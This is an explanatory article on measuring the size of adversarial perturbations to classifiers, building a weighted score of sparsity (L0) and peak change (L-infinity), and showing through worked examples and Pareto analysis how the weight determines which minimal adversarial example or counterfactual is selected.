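# Choosing minimal adversarial examples with a weighted score for perturbation size and sparsity

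## Adversarial examples and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after slight changes to its pixel colours, even though the photograph still shows a cat. Researchers build such examples to test whether a very small change is enough to produce an error, which would mean the model is fragile.

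An attack often finds several adversarial examples for one input, and an evaluator may want the minimal one. The choice depends on how the evaluator measures the change, since one example may alter a single pixel drastically while another alters every pixel too slightly for a viewer to notice. Some evaluators use a single measure, and others combine the number of changes and their magnitude in a weighted score.

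### Classifiers, perturbations and targets

A classifier takes a list x of d numbers, called input values, and returns a label, C(x). A greyscale image has one input value per pixel and a colour image has three, so each 32-by-32 colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 input values. Researchers usually scale these values to the range 0 to 1. The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation.

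An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any label other than the true one, y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns a particular wrong label, t, and usually needs a larger change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their attack had to change an average of 48 pixels to get any wrong label, 410 to get a randomly chosen one, and 5,200 to get the label the model considered least likely.

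An attack program cannot check whether an altered image still belongs to its true class. Evaluators rely on the size of the change instead, since a small enough change should not turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Size is only an approximate test, and Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

### The minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems

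A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Writing ‖δ‖ for the size of δ under whichever measure the evaluator has chosen, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The last condition keeps the input valid, because no pixel can be brighter than white. For a targeted attack, C(x + δ) = t replaces C(x + δ) ≠ y.

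A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit, ε, and looks for any success within it. It usually does so by driving up the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, derive both problems from a single trade-off: a more confident misclassification costs a larger perturbation.

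For each input, a fixed-budget attack returns only whether it found an adversarial example within one limit. That is enough when the threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker may make, already includes a limit. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, which lets the evaluator work out the result at every limit.

The size of a successful adversarial example is an upper bound on the true minimum. A failed search doesn't rule out an adversarial example, because a better attack might have found one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every distance an attack finds as an upper bound. The paper also found that conclusions drawn at a single size limit are unstable. When the limit was moved away from its customary value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in a robustness ranking based on Euclidean distance.

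### Four measures of size

Most of the literature uses four measures:

- L0 is the number of input values with δᵢ ≠ 0.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- L-infinity, or peak change, is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

Two perturbations of a four-value input are enough to make them disagree.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
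|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

By L0 and L1 the single large change is smaller. By L2 and L-infinity the four moderate changes are smaller.

L0 also needs a stated unit. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts input values, so the same pixel adds 3. An L0 of 30 in one paper may therefore describe the same perturbation as an L0 of 10 in another.

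The other three measures constrain one another. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the standard bounds for a list of d numbers:

- L-infinity ≤ L1 ≤ d × L-infinity
- L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ √d × L-infinity
- L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d × L2

The perturbations in the table are the two extreme cases. All three measures are equal when only one value changes. When every value changes by the same amount, L1 and L2 are as large as the bounds permit, which here is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for L1 and √4 × 0.3 = 0.6 for L2.

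The gap is modest with four input values, but it grows with d. A common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 input values by that amount has an L1 of about 96 and an L2 of about 1.7. Scionis and colleagues list limits of 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2 on the same dataset, so a perturbation can meet the limit under one measure and far exceed it under another.

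### Why L1 stands in for L0

L0 is not a true norm. Under Lu's definition, a norm is zero only when every entry is zero, the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms, and multiplying every entry by a number multiplies the norm by that number's absolute value. L0 breaks the last rule, because halving (0.9, 0, 0, 0) to (0.45, 0, 0, 0) leaves L0 at 1. Many authors call it a pseudo-norm for this reason.

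The same property prevents the usual search method, gradient descent, from working, because it repeatedly adjusts each input value in the direction that lowers the objective. L0 stays the same when a change shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01 and drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so the gradient at any nonzero change is zero and gives no direction. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten input values out of 3,072. Cinà and colleagues note in *σ-zero* that minimising L0 is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation, adding δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001) for the change δᵢ to each input value. A change of 0.3 then adds 0.99 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, so shrinking a change lowers the total.

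L1 is the older and simpler substitute for L0. Input values between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so each changed value adds at most 1 to L1 and exactly 1 to L0, and L1 never exceeds L0. The classical result behind this substitution, stated in *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), is that L1 is the convex envelope of L0 when all entries lie between −1 and 1. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds L0. For a single entry δ in this range, L0 is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else, and its convex envelope is the V-shaped curve |δ|. *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l 0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls* (2021) adds that L1 is the tightest norm below L0 on the unit ball of every Lp norm, the family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity.

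Convexity helps because a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one, although the requirement that the model misclassify the input is still non-convex. L1 also pushes small changes all the way to zero, because its slope is the same for a change of 0.01 as for one of 0.9.

The L1 norm is still a substitute for the number of changed input values, and it can be misleading. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a smaller L1 norm than (0.9, 0, 0, 0) (0.4 versus 0.9), but it changes four input values instead of one.

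### What each measure tends to produce

Minimising L0 or L1 tends to give a few large changes, while minimising L-infinity tends to give many small ones. To see why, suppose the input is (0, 0, 0, 0), and a linear model multiplies the four values by 3, 2, 2 and 2, adds the results, and changes its label once the total reaches 2.7.

- Under L1, the cheapest route puts everything on the input value with the largest multiplier: (0.9, 0, 0, 0).
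- Under L-infinity, it moves every input value equally: (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), since 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.
- Under L2, it spreads the change in proportion to the multipliers: roughly (0.39, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26), with a length of 0.59.
- Under L0, (0.9, 0, 0, 0) is minimal, but so is (1, 0, 0, 0), because the count ignores how large a change is.

Both perturbations from the table above therefore fool this model, and each is the minimal adversarial example under its own measure.

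*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that under a fixed L-infinity limit, the possible effect on a linear model grows with the number of input values, because many small changes add up. If black is 0 and white is 1, changing each of 3,072 input values by 0.01 can move the model's total by about 31 times the average size of its multipliers, while changing one value from black to white moves the total by the size of a single multiplier.

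The pattern largely holds for neural networks, although they are not linear. On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 13 of 1,024 pixels on average. Their L-infinity attack kept the largest change to 0.013 on average, about three of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.

A perturbation can change as few pixels as possible and still be conspicuous. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, observed that L0 attacks leave isolated pixels with extreme values. In one illustration, a pixel's blue value rises from 0.62 to 0.96 while its red and green values barely change. They trained a detector to exploit this, and on CIFAR-10 it caught 97.1% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack.

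### Early history

The attacks described here are of historical interest. None of them is among the seven minimum-norm solvers that Scionis and colleagues pooled in 2026.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and posed the targeted minimum-norm problem under L2. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised the loss for the target label plus a constant c times the size of the perturbation, and searched for the smallest c that produced that label. One test used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel, an L2 of about 1.8, made a small network misclassify every image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 per pixel made it misclassify only 4.3% of the images.

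Goodfellow and colleagues used L-infinity a year later. Their fast gradient sign method, an early fixed-budget attack, takes a single step that moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Carlini and Wagner then built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity, but not for L1. Their L2 attack used gradient descent directly, and their L0 attack ran the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. The gradient of L-infinity acts only on the largest change, so two changes of nearly equal size took turns being the largest and the search oscillated. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each successful round. They tested all three attacks against defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attackers'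 success from 95% to 0.5%, and each attack succeeded on every image.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two percentages summarise an attack over a whole test set. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example. At a limit ε, it is:

success rate(ε) = (number of inputs with distance ≤ ε) ÷ (number of inputs attacked)

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) computes it as 1 minus the success rate, which works only if inputs the model already gets wrong count as successes at distance zero.

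Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any attack, and an attack then fools it on 45 of the other 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack's success rate is 55% if all 100 images count, but 50% if only the 90 that the model originally classified correctly count. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper estimate.

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report a mean or median distance instead. A mean that includes only successes can make a poor attack look better than it is. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their L2 attack on the hardest MNIST targets, one version had a mean distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the inputs, while another had a mean distance of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every failure an infinite distance and reporting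 the median.

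## Writing the weighted distance score

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives the reasoning behind a weighted distance score, arguing that a sensible distance between images should reflect which pixels differ, how much they differ, or both, and that the balance can depend on the domain.

The simplest version uses L0 for sparsity and L-infinity for magnitude. Adding the two directly does not work. If input values run from 0 to 1, changing one more value adds 1 to L0 but can never reduce L-infinity by as much as 1, so the sum would always favour the example with the fewest changes, however large they were.

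### Building the score

Dividing each measure by its largest possible value solves this problem. L0 cannot exceed n, the number of input values (d in the earlier formulas), so L0/n is the share of values that changed. L-infinity cannot exceed R, the width of the valid range, so L-infinity/R is the peak as a share of the largest possible change. R is 1 for images on a scale from 0 to 1, and 255 for images in ordinary brightness steps. A weight, w, between 0 and 1 then sets the balance:

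S = w × L0/n + (1 − w) × L-infinity/R

S is 0 for an unchanged input and never exceeds 1. A lower score means that the example is closer to the original.

With w = 0.5, the two four-value perturbations used earlier score as follows:

- (0.9, 0, 0, 0): S = 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575
- (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3): S = 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

The single large change has the lower score, although its peak is three times as high.

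### The exchange rate

The weight fixes how much the peak must fall to justify one more changed value. Suppose one candidate changes one more value than another but has a peak that is lower by Δ. The extra change raises the score by w/n, and the lower peak reduces it by (1 − w)Δ/R. The score falls overall only if:

(1 − w)Δ/R > w/n, which means Δ > wR/((1 − w)n)

For n = 100, R = 1 and w = 0.5, adding one change lowers the score only if the peak falls by more than 0.01. The required drop grows in proportion to the number of added changes. Replacing one change of 0.90 with ten smaller ones adds nine changes, so it lowers the score only if the new peak is below 0.81.

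The formula also explains the four-value result. With n = 4, each extra change must lower the peak by more than 0.25, so three must lower it by more than 0.75, but they lowered it by only 0.6.

The rate is proportional to w/(1 − w), so it grows faster than w. For the 100-value input, it is 0.0025 at w = 0.2, 0.01 at w = 0.5 and 0.04 at w = 0.8. At w = 0, extra changes do not affect the score, and at w = 1, no drop in the peak can offset an extra change.

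### The three-part score in MACE and GeCo

Published scores of this kind come mainly from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's data that would flip a model's decision, such as the rise in income that would get a loan approved. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) observe in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that the programs that generate these explanations differ in how they define closeness to the original data.

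*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) describes finding a counterfactual explanation as structurally close to finding a minimal adversarial example, and even equivalent under some settings. Their purposes differ because an explanation should suggest something a person could realistically do. This affects which changes are allowed, but the same formula can measure them.

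Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, proposed a score with three measures for their system, MACE. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, adopted it for a faster system and wrote it as:

S = α × L0/n + β × L1/n + γ × L-infinity, where α + β + γ = 1

None of the three weights may be negative. Here n is the number of features, such as age or income. R does not appear because both systems first divide each numerical change by that feature's range. Setting α = w, β = 0 and γ = 1 − w gives the two-part score.

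Karimi and colleagues did not divide L0 and L1 by the number of features, J. To keep the score between 0 and 1, they instead required (α + β)/J + γ = 1. This looks like a slip, because with ten features it allows α = 10 and β = γ = 0, which gives a score of 100 when every feature changes. The constraint J(α + β) + γ = 1 does keep the score between 0 and 1, and it is equivalent to the GeCo version.

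Both systems need a score with a known maximum. MACE translates the model and the distance into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and halves it after each check, so ten checks locate the minimum to within about 0.001. GeCo uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates. It adds more than 1 to the score of any candidate that has not flipped the decision, so every success ranks ahead of every failure.

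MACE provides no evidence on how to mix the measures. Schleich and Zhang describe it as fixed at β = 1, which means it uses L1 alone. Karimi and colleagues used L0, L1 and L-infinity in their published experiments, but one at a time.

Combined scores remain a minority choice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still describes a single norm as the most widely used measure of change, and credits the linear combination to Karimi and colleagues. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists combined distances as one option among many. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, measures distance and sparsity separately.

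### What GeCo found about the weights

Schleich and Zhang tested GeCo on two common datasets. Credit has 14 variables and concerns missed credit-card payments in Taiwan. Adult has 12 and concerns whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000.

With L1 alone, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average to flip a decision tree's answers on Credit. Schleich and Zhang then tried a mixture of half L0 and half L1, and another with roughly a third of each measure. With either mixture, GeCo always changed exactly one feature on both datasets. That single change could be larger than the several changes it replaced, so they advise including L0 only to limit the number of features changed.

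The exchange rate explains the result with equal weights on L0 and L1. When L1 is the magnitude term, both terms are divided by n, so n cancels out. Changing one more feature then lowers the score only if L1 falls by more than α/β, which is 1 here. A single changed feature has an L1 of at most 1, so no candidate with more changes can score lower. If changing one feature is enough to flip the decision, equal weights therefore guarantee a one-feature answer, provided the search finds it. A smaller weight on L0 might give a different result. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, for example, L1 would have to fall by only about 0.11. Schleich and Zhang did not report a setting like that.

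They also found that L-infinity made no significant difference, and suggested that L1 may already have limited the largest change. Another explanation is that L1 and L-infinity are equal when only one feature changes, so they rank one-feature answers identically. Either way, the finding is weak evidence about images, where a perturbation may alter thousands of values.

Another test used artificial classifiers with known best answers. Each classifier approved an applicant only if certain features passed set thresholds. Schleich and Zhang ran GeCo on 100 people from Credit who failed every threshold. When one, two, three or four changes were needed, GeCo made 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 on average with L1 alone, and exactly the number needed with half the weight on L0. When five or more were needed, the two settings gave the same counts because the search ran longer and tried more combinations.

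The search caused the extra changes, not L1 itself. On these classifiers, changing an unnecessary feature increases L1 without any benefit, so the true L1 minimum also has the right number of changes. The L0 term helped because it increased the penalty for each unnecessary change. The search also mattered in the comparison with MACE on Credit. Both systems minimised L1, but MACE changed 3.39 features on average and GeCo changed 1.27.

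### Choosing the magnitude term

L-infinity reflects only the largest change. For example, one perturbation of a 100-value input might change ten values by 0.30, while another changes one value by 0.30 and nine by 0.01. Both have an L0 of 10 and an L-infinity of 0.30, so they have the same score at every weight, although the total change is 3.0 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

L1 and L2 can tell them apart. The largest possible value is Rn for L1 and R√n for L2, so those are the natural divisors. The table uses R = 1 and w = 0.5.

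| Magnitude term | Score: ten changes of 0.30 | Score: one of 0.30, nine of 0.01 | Fall needed to justify one more change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity/R | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.01 in L-infinity |
| L2/(R√n) | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.1 in L2 |
| L1/(Rn) | 0.065 | 0.052 | 1 in L1 |

The last column shows why an evaluator cannot swap one magnitude term for another and keep the same weight. With L1, a weight of 0.5 always favours a one-value change if one succeeds, but with L-infinity, the same weight can favour changing many more values to make the largest change slightly smaller.

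Results from MACE show how much the choice of measure can matter. Karimi and colleagues looked for the nearest counterfactuals for 500 people in the Adult dataset, using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13.2% of cases under L0, 20.4% under L1 and 84.4% under L-infinity. A likely reason is that L-infinity counts only the largest change, so every other feature can change by up to that amount without increasing the distance. Some of the age changes did reduce the distance, though, because the nearest L-infinity distance rose by 32.8% on average when they ruled out changes of age.

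The sparsity term in S penalises unnecessary changes, since each one adds w/n. It does not help to separate perturbations whose changes are all necessary and differ only in size. The three-part score separates the two perturbations above for any positive β. With α = 0.45, β = 0.10 and γ = 0.45, they score 0.183 and 0.180.

L1 also overlaps with L0, because both favour sparse changes. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that L1 was the most common distance in their review, and that some researchers prefer it because its solutions are sparse. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the sizes of the changes under L2 follow a power law, with many small changes and a few much larger ones. The elastic-net score adds L1 to the square of L2.

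*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a different magnitude term, cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It combines this with the share of features changed. Cosine distance misses changes in scale, so halving every value in an image gives a distance of zero because the direction stays the same.

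### What counts as a change

For colour images, the evaluator must decide whether to count changed pixels or changed individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner counted pixels because they did not think it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour but not another. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also counts a pixel once if any of its colours changes.

In L0/n, the divisor n must use the same unit as the count L0. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 input values, three per pixel. When all three colours of a pixel change, the pixel adds 1/1,024 whether the evaluator counts pixels or input values, since 3/3,072 = 1/1,024. When only blue changes, the pixel adds 1/1,024 if the evaluator counts pixels, but 1/3,072 if it counts input values. Counting pixels therefore penalises isolated colour changes more heavily. Dividing a pixel count by 3,072 would cut the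 sparsity term to a third of its proper size. Tables raise a similar problem when one category takes up several columns.

Another decision is whether to count very small changes. Instead of counting every nonzero change, an evaluator can set a tolerance, τ, and count only changes larger than τ:

L0(τ) = the number of input values with |δᵢ| > τ

A natural value is about 0.002, half the step between the 256 brightness levels that ordinary image files use to store each input value. Any smaller change disappears when a program rounds the values to save the image.

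A tolerance that is too high can hide an entire attack. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.005, L0 would be zero even if every pixel had changed. An evaluator can check for this by setting the ignored changes to zero and running the model again. If the correct label returns, the small changes were part of the attack and should count.

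### Dividing by the number of input values

For a single input, dividing L0 by n only changes the meaning of the weight w, because the raw count gives the same ranking if the evaluator adjusts w to match. For an input with 100 values, a weight of 0.5 on L0/n gives the same ranking as a weight of about 0.0099 on L0.

In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) used the score L2 + γ × L0, where L0 is the raw count of changed features. Changing one more feature lowers this score only if L2 falls by more than γ. They set γ to 1 for a dataset of news articles with 58 features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, that value always favours a one-feature change over any larger set. The choice of γ did not affect their results because their search reduces L2 and then L0 in separate steps, without using γ.

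The division matters more when inputs differ in size, because the same weight then sets a different trade-off between perturbation size and sparsity. The table again uses R = 1 and w = 0.5.

| Input | n | Fall in peak needed to justify one more change |
|---|---|---|
| Four-value example | 4 | 0.25 |
| 100-value example | 100 | 0.01 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 0.0013 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.00033 |
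| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0000066 |

With a weight of 0.5, lowering the largest change by one brightness step would offset three more changed values on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 590 on the photograph. Equal weighting therefore does little to limit the number of changes on a large image.

The divisor for magnitude can also vary. Dividing by the range works well for images, where every input value has the same limits. For tables, some researchers divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median. Chou and colleagues describe this method in earlier work on counterfactuals, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses it with L1. This divisor accounts for how much a feature normally varies, but the score no longer has a maximum of 1. The method also fails when more than half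 of a feature's values are identical, because the deviation is then zero.

### When raw and normalised distances disagree

Normalising can reverse a comparison between models. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) trained simple linear classifiers (logistic regression) to distinguish handwritten 7s from 9s in MNIST. Some models used all 784 pixels and others as few as ten. Bao and colleagues then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model.

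The raw L1 distance was three times as large for the 784-pixel model as for the ten-pixel model, which made the 784-pixel model look more robust. Bao and colleagues then divided L1 by the number of pixels and L2 by the square root of that number, and left L-infinity unchanged. The ten-pixel model looked more robust after this normalisation. They report that its distance was 4 times as large as the 784-pixel model's under L1, 7 times under L2 and 10 times under L-infinity.

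The L1 figure does not fit the paper's formula. Dividing by 10 instead of 784 multiplies the smaller model's relative distance by 78.4. Its raw distance was a third of the larger model's, so its normalised distance should be about 26 times as large, not 4. Normalising reverses the verdict under L1 whether the correct figure is 4 or 26. The L2 figure is consistent with the formula, because the square root of 78.4 is about 8.9 and the smaller model's raw L2 distance was somewhat lower. For L-infinity, the paper states in one sentence that the distance falls as pixels are removed, but the surrounding text and the tenfold figure both indicate a rise.

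Bao and colleagues argue that the normalised distances are the fairer test, but dividing by the number of pixels favours small models. If two models needed the same total change, the ten-pixel model would still appear 78 times as robust under L1. In support of their view, they found that the statistical difference between adversarial and genuine images grew as the number of pixels fell. However, the difference between two sets of genuine images grew at roughly the same rate, which weakens that evidence. The L-infinity result is more convincing because it is not divided by the number of pixels.

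Like normalised L1, L0/n is smaller for the same change when the input has more values. Changing five values adds 0.5 to L0/n in a ten-value input but only 0.006 in a 784-value input. The score can rank adversarial examples of one input, where n is fixed, but comparing models with different input sizes also requires the raw L0.

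## How the weight decides which example is selected

Suppose an attack on a 100-value input, with values from 0 to 1, finds four adversarial examples. Candidate A changes 1 value by 0.90, B changes 10 by 0.30 each, C changes all 100 by 0.04 each, and D changes 40 by 0.25 each. The last three columns give the weighted score, S, at three weights.

| Candidate | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | S at w = 0.1 | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.9 |
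|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.811 | 0.455 | 0.099 |
| B | 10 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| C | 100 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.136 | 0.520 | 0.904 |
| D | 40 | 10.00 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.385 |

A is the minimal example under L0 and L1, and C is the minimal example under L2 and L-infinity. B is not minimal under any of the four measures, even though its largest change is a third of A's and it changes a tenth as many values as C does. The weighted score selects C at w = 0.1, B at w = 0.5, and A at w = 0.9.

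### Switching points

With n = 100 and R = 1, each candidate's score is a straight line in w:

- A: 0.90 − 0.89w
- B: 0.30 − 0.20w
- C: 0.04 + 0.96w
- D: 0.25 + 0.15w

The example with the lowest line at a given weight is selected, so the selection changes where the two lowest lines cross. B and C cross where 0.30 − 0.20w = 0.04 + 0.96w, which gives w = 0.26/1.16, or about 0.224. A and B cross where 0.90 − 0.89w = 0.30 − 0.20w, which gives w = 0.60/0.69, or about 0.870. C is therefore selected below 0.224, B between 0.224 and 0.870, and A above 0.870.

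The same calculation works for any two candidates when one changes fewer values and the other has a lower peak:

w = (difference in L-infinity/R) ÷ (difference in L0/n + difference in L-infinity/R)

The four candidates form six pairs, each with a crossing, but only two of the crossings are switching points, where the selected example changes. A and C, for example, tie at w = 0.465 with a score of 0.486, but B scores 0.207 there and remains selected.

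*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that the weights at which a candidate wins form one unbroken range, which may be empty. If B wins at 0.3 and at 0.8, it also wins at every weight in between. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) shows that ties are rare. With two measures, different trade-offs can tie for first place at no more than a countable number of weights, even with infinitely many candidates.

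Most people will find the switching points, weights of 0.224 and 0.870, easier to judge when they are converted to the exchange rate described earlier. Moving from A to B lowers the peak by 0.60 and adds nine changes, a fall of 0.067 per added change, or 17 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Moving from B to C lowers it by 0.26 and adds 90 changes, a fall of 0.0029 per added change, or about 0.7 of a step. B is the right choice for an evaluator who would accept another changed value in return for a 17-step fall in the peak, but not for a fall of 0.7 of a step.

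### Pareto-optimal candidates

A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) apply this definition to adversarial examples, using three measures: L0, L2 and the model's confidence in the true label. They prefer this approach to a weighted objective partly because a weighted attack's result is sensitive to the weights.

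All four candidates here are Pareto-optimal on L0 and L-infinity. For instance, D has a lower peak than A and B and changes fewer values than C. A fifth candidate that changed 50 values by 0.30 would not qualify, because B has the same peak and changes 40 fewer values.

Which example is selected depends on the measures the evaluator uses. On L0 and L2, A beats both B and D outright, so only A and C are Pareto-optimal. Replacing L-infinity/R in the score with L2/(R√n) would therefore mean B could no longer be selected. C would win below w = 0.048 and A at every weight above it. On L0 and L1, A beats all three of the others.

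If both weights are positive, a weighted sum selects only Pareto-optimal candidates. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state this standard result in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* and note that the guarantee weakens when a weight is zero. At w = 1, for instance, a candidate that changed one value by 0.95 would tie with A because the score would not include the peak. Some Pareto-optimal candidates, such as D, are not selected at any weight.

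### Why no weight selects D

D scores lower than B only when w is below 0.143, and lower than C only when w is above 0.259, so D is never selected. It comes closest to being selected at w = 0.224, where it scores 0.284 and B and C both score 0.255.

The reason is visible in a plot with L0/n on the horizontal axis and L-infinity on the vertical axis. B is at (0.10, 0.30), C is at (1.00, 0.04) and D is at (0.40, 0.25). A straight line from B to C passes through (0.40, 0.213), directly below D.

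That position rules D out. The point (0.40, 0.213) lies a third of the way from B to C, so its score is always two-thirds of B's score plus one-third of C's. An average cannot be lower than both of its numbers, so B or C always scores at least as low as this point. The point scores lower than D at every weight below 1, because it has the same L0/n and a lower peak. At w = 1 only the number of changes matters, and B scores lower than D because it has fewer.

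Comparing the reduction in peak per added change leads to the same conclusion. Going from B to D adds 30 changes and lowers the peak by 0.05, or 0.0017 per change. Going from D to C adds 60 changes and lowers it by 0.21, or 0.0035 per change. Because the second step lowers the peak about twice as much per change, an evaluator who thinks the first step is worthwhile should continue to C.

### The convex boundary

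*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains the general limit with lines of equal score. All points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Minimising the score means moving this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a candidate. Changing the weight tilts the line, but the last candidate it touches is always on the lower convex boundary, which has the shape of a string pulled tight around the underside of the points. Here the boundary runs from A to B to C, and D lies above it.

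Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, uses the standard terms, calling a Pareto-optimal point supported if some weighted sum selects it and unsupported otherwise. The selected example changes at the weights where −w/(1 − w) equals the slope of a boundary segment. The segment from A to B has a slope of −6.67, which gives w = 0.870, and the segment from B to C has a slope of −0.289, which gives w = 0.224. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) proves the one-to-one match between weights and faces of the boundary for any number of measures.

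A small improvement can make an unsupported candidate selectable. If a better attack cut D's peak from 0.25 to 0.20, D would drop below the line through B and C and be selected for weights between 0.211 and 0.250. If D were exactly on the line, it would tie with B and C at w = 0.224 and would not be selected at any other weight. Klemenc and Scagliotti give an extreme case in which every possible trade-off lies on one straight line. Equal weights leave all of them tied, and any other weight selects one of the two ends.

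Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on two artificial Pareto fronts, which are curves of Pareto-optimal trade-offs. One curve bulged towards the origin and the other away from it, and Frommann took 10,001 points on each. On the curve that bulged away, the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints, switching from one to the other as the weight rose. On the curve that bulged towards the origin, it selected many intermediate points, but the curve's formula implies that about half of the weights still select an endpoint. Evenly spaced weights therefore do not give evenly spaced compromises, even when the weighted sum can reach every compromise.

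A weighted sum is certain to reach every point on the Pareto front only if the front has no dents of this kind. De Weer and colleagues found that dents and gaps can appear when a front combines several families of solutions. They designed small bar structures to be both light and stiff, using layouts of two, four and eight bars. Each layout produced an unbroken front, but the combined front jumped wherever the best layout changed. Adversarial examples from different attacks, or from different starting points of one attack, could combine in the same way. A short list of candidates makes dents even more likely, because no other candidates fill the space between them.

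### How much a missed candidate matters

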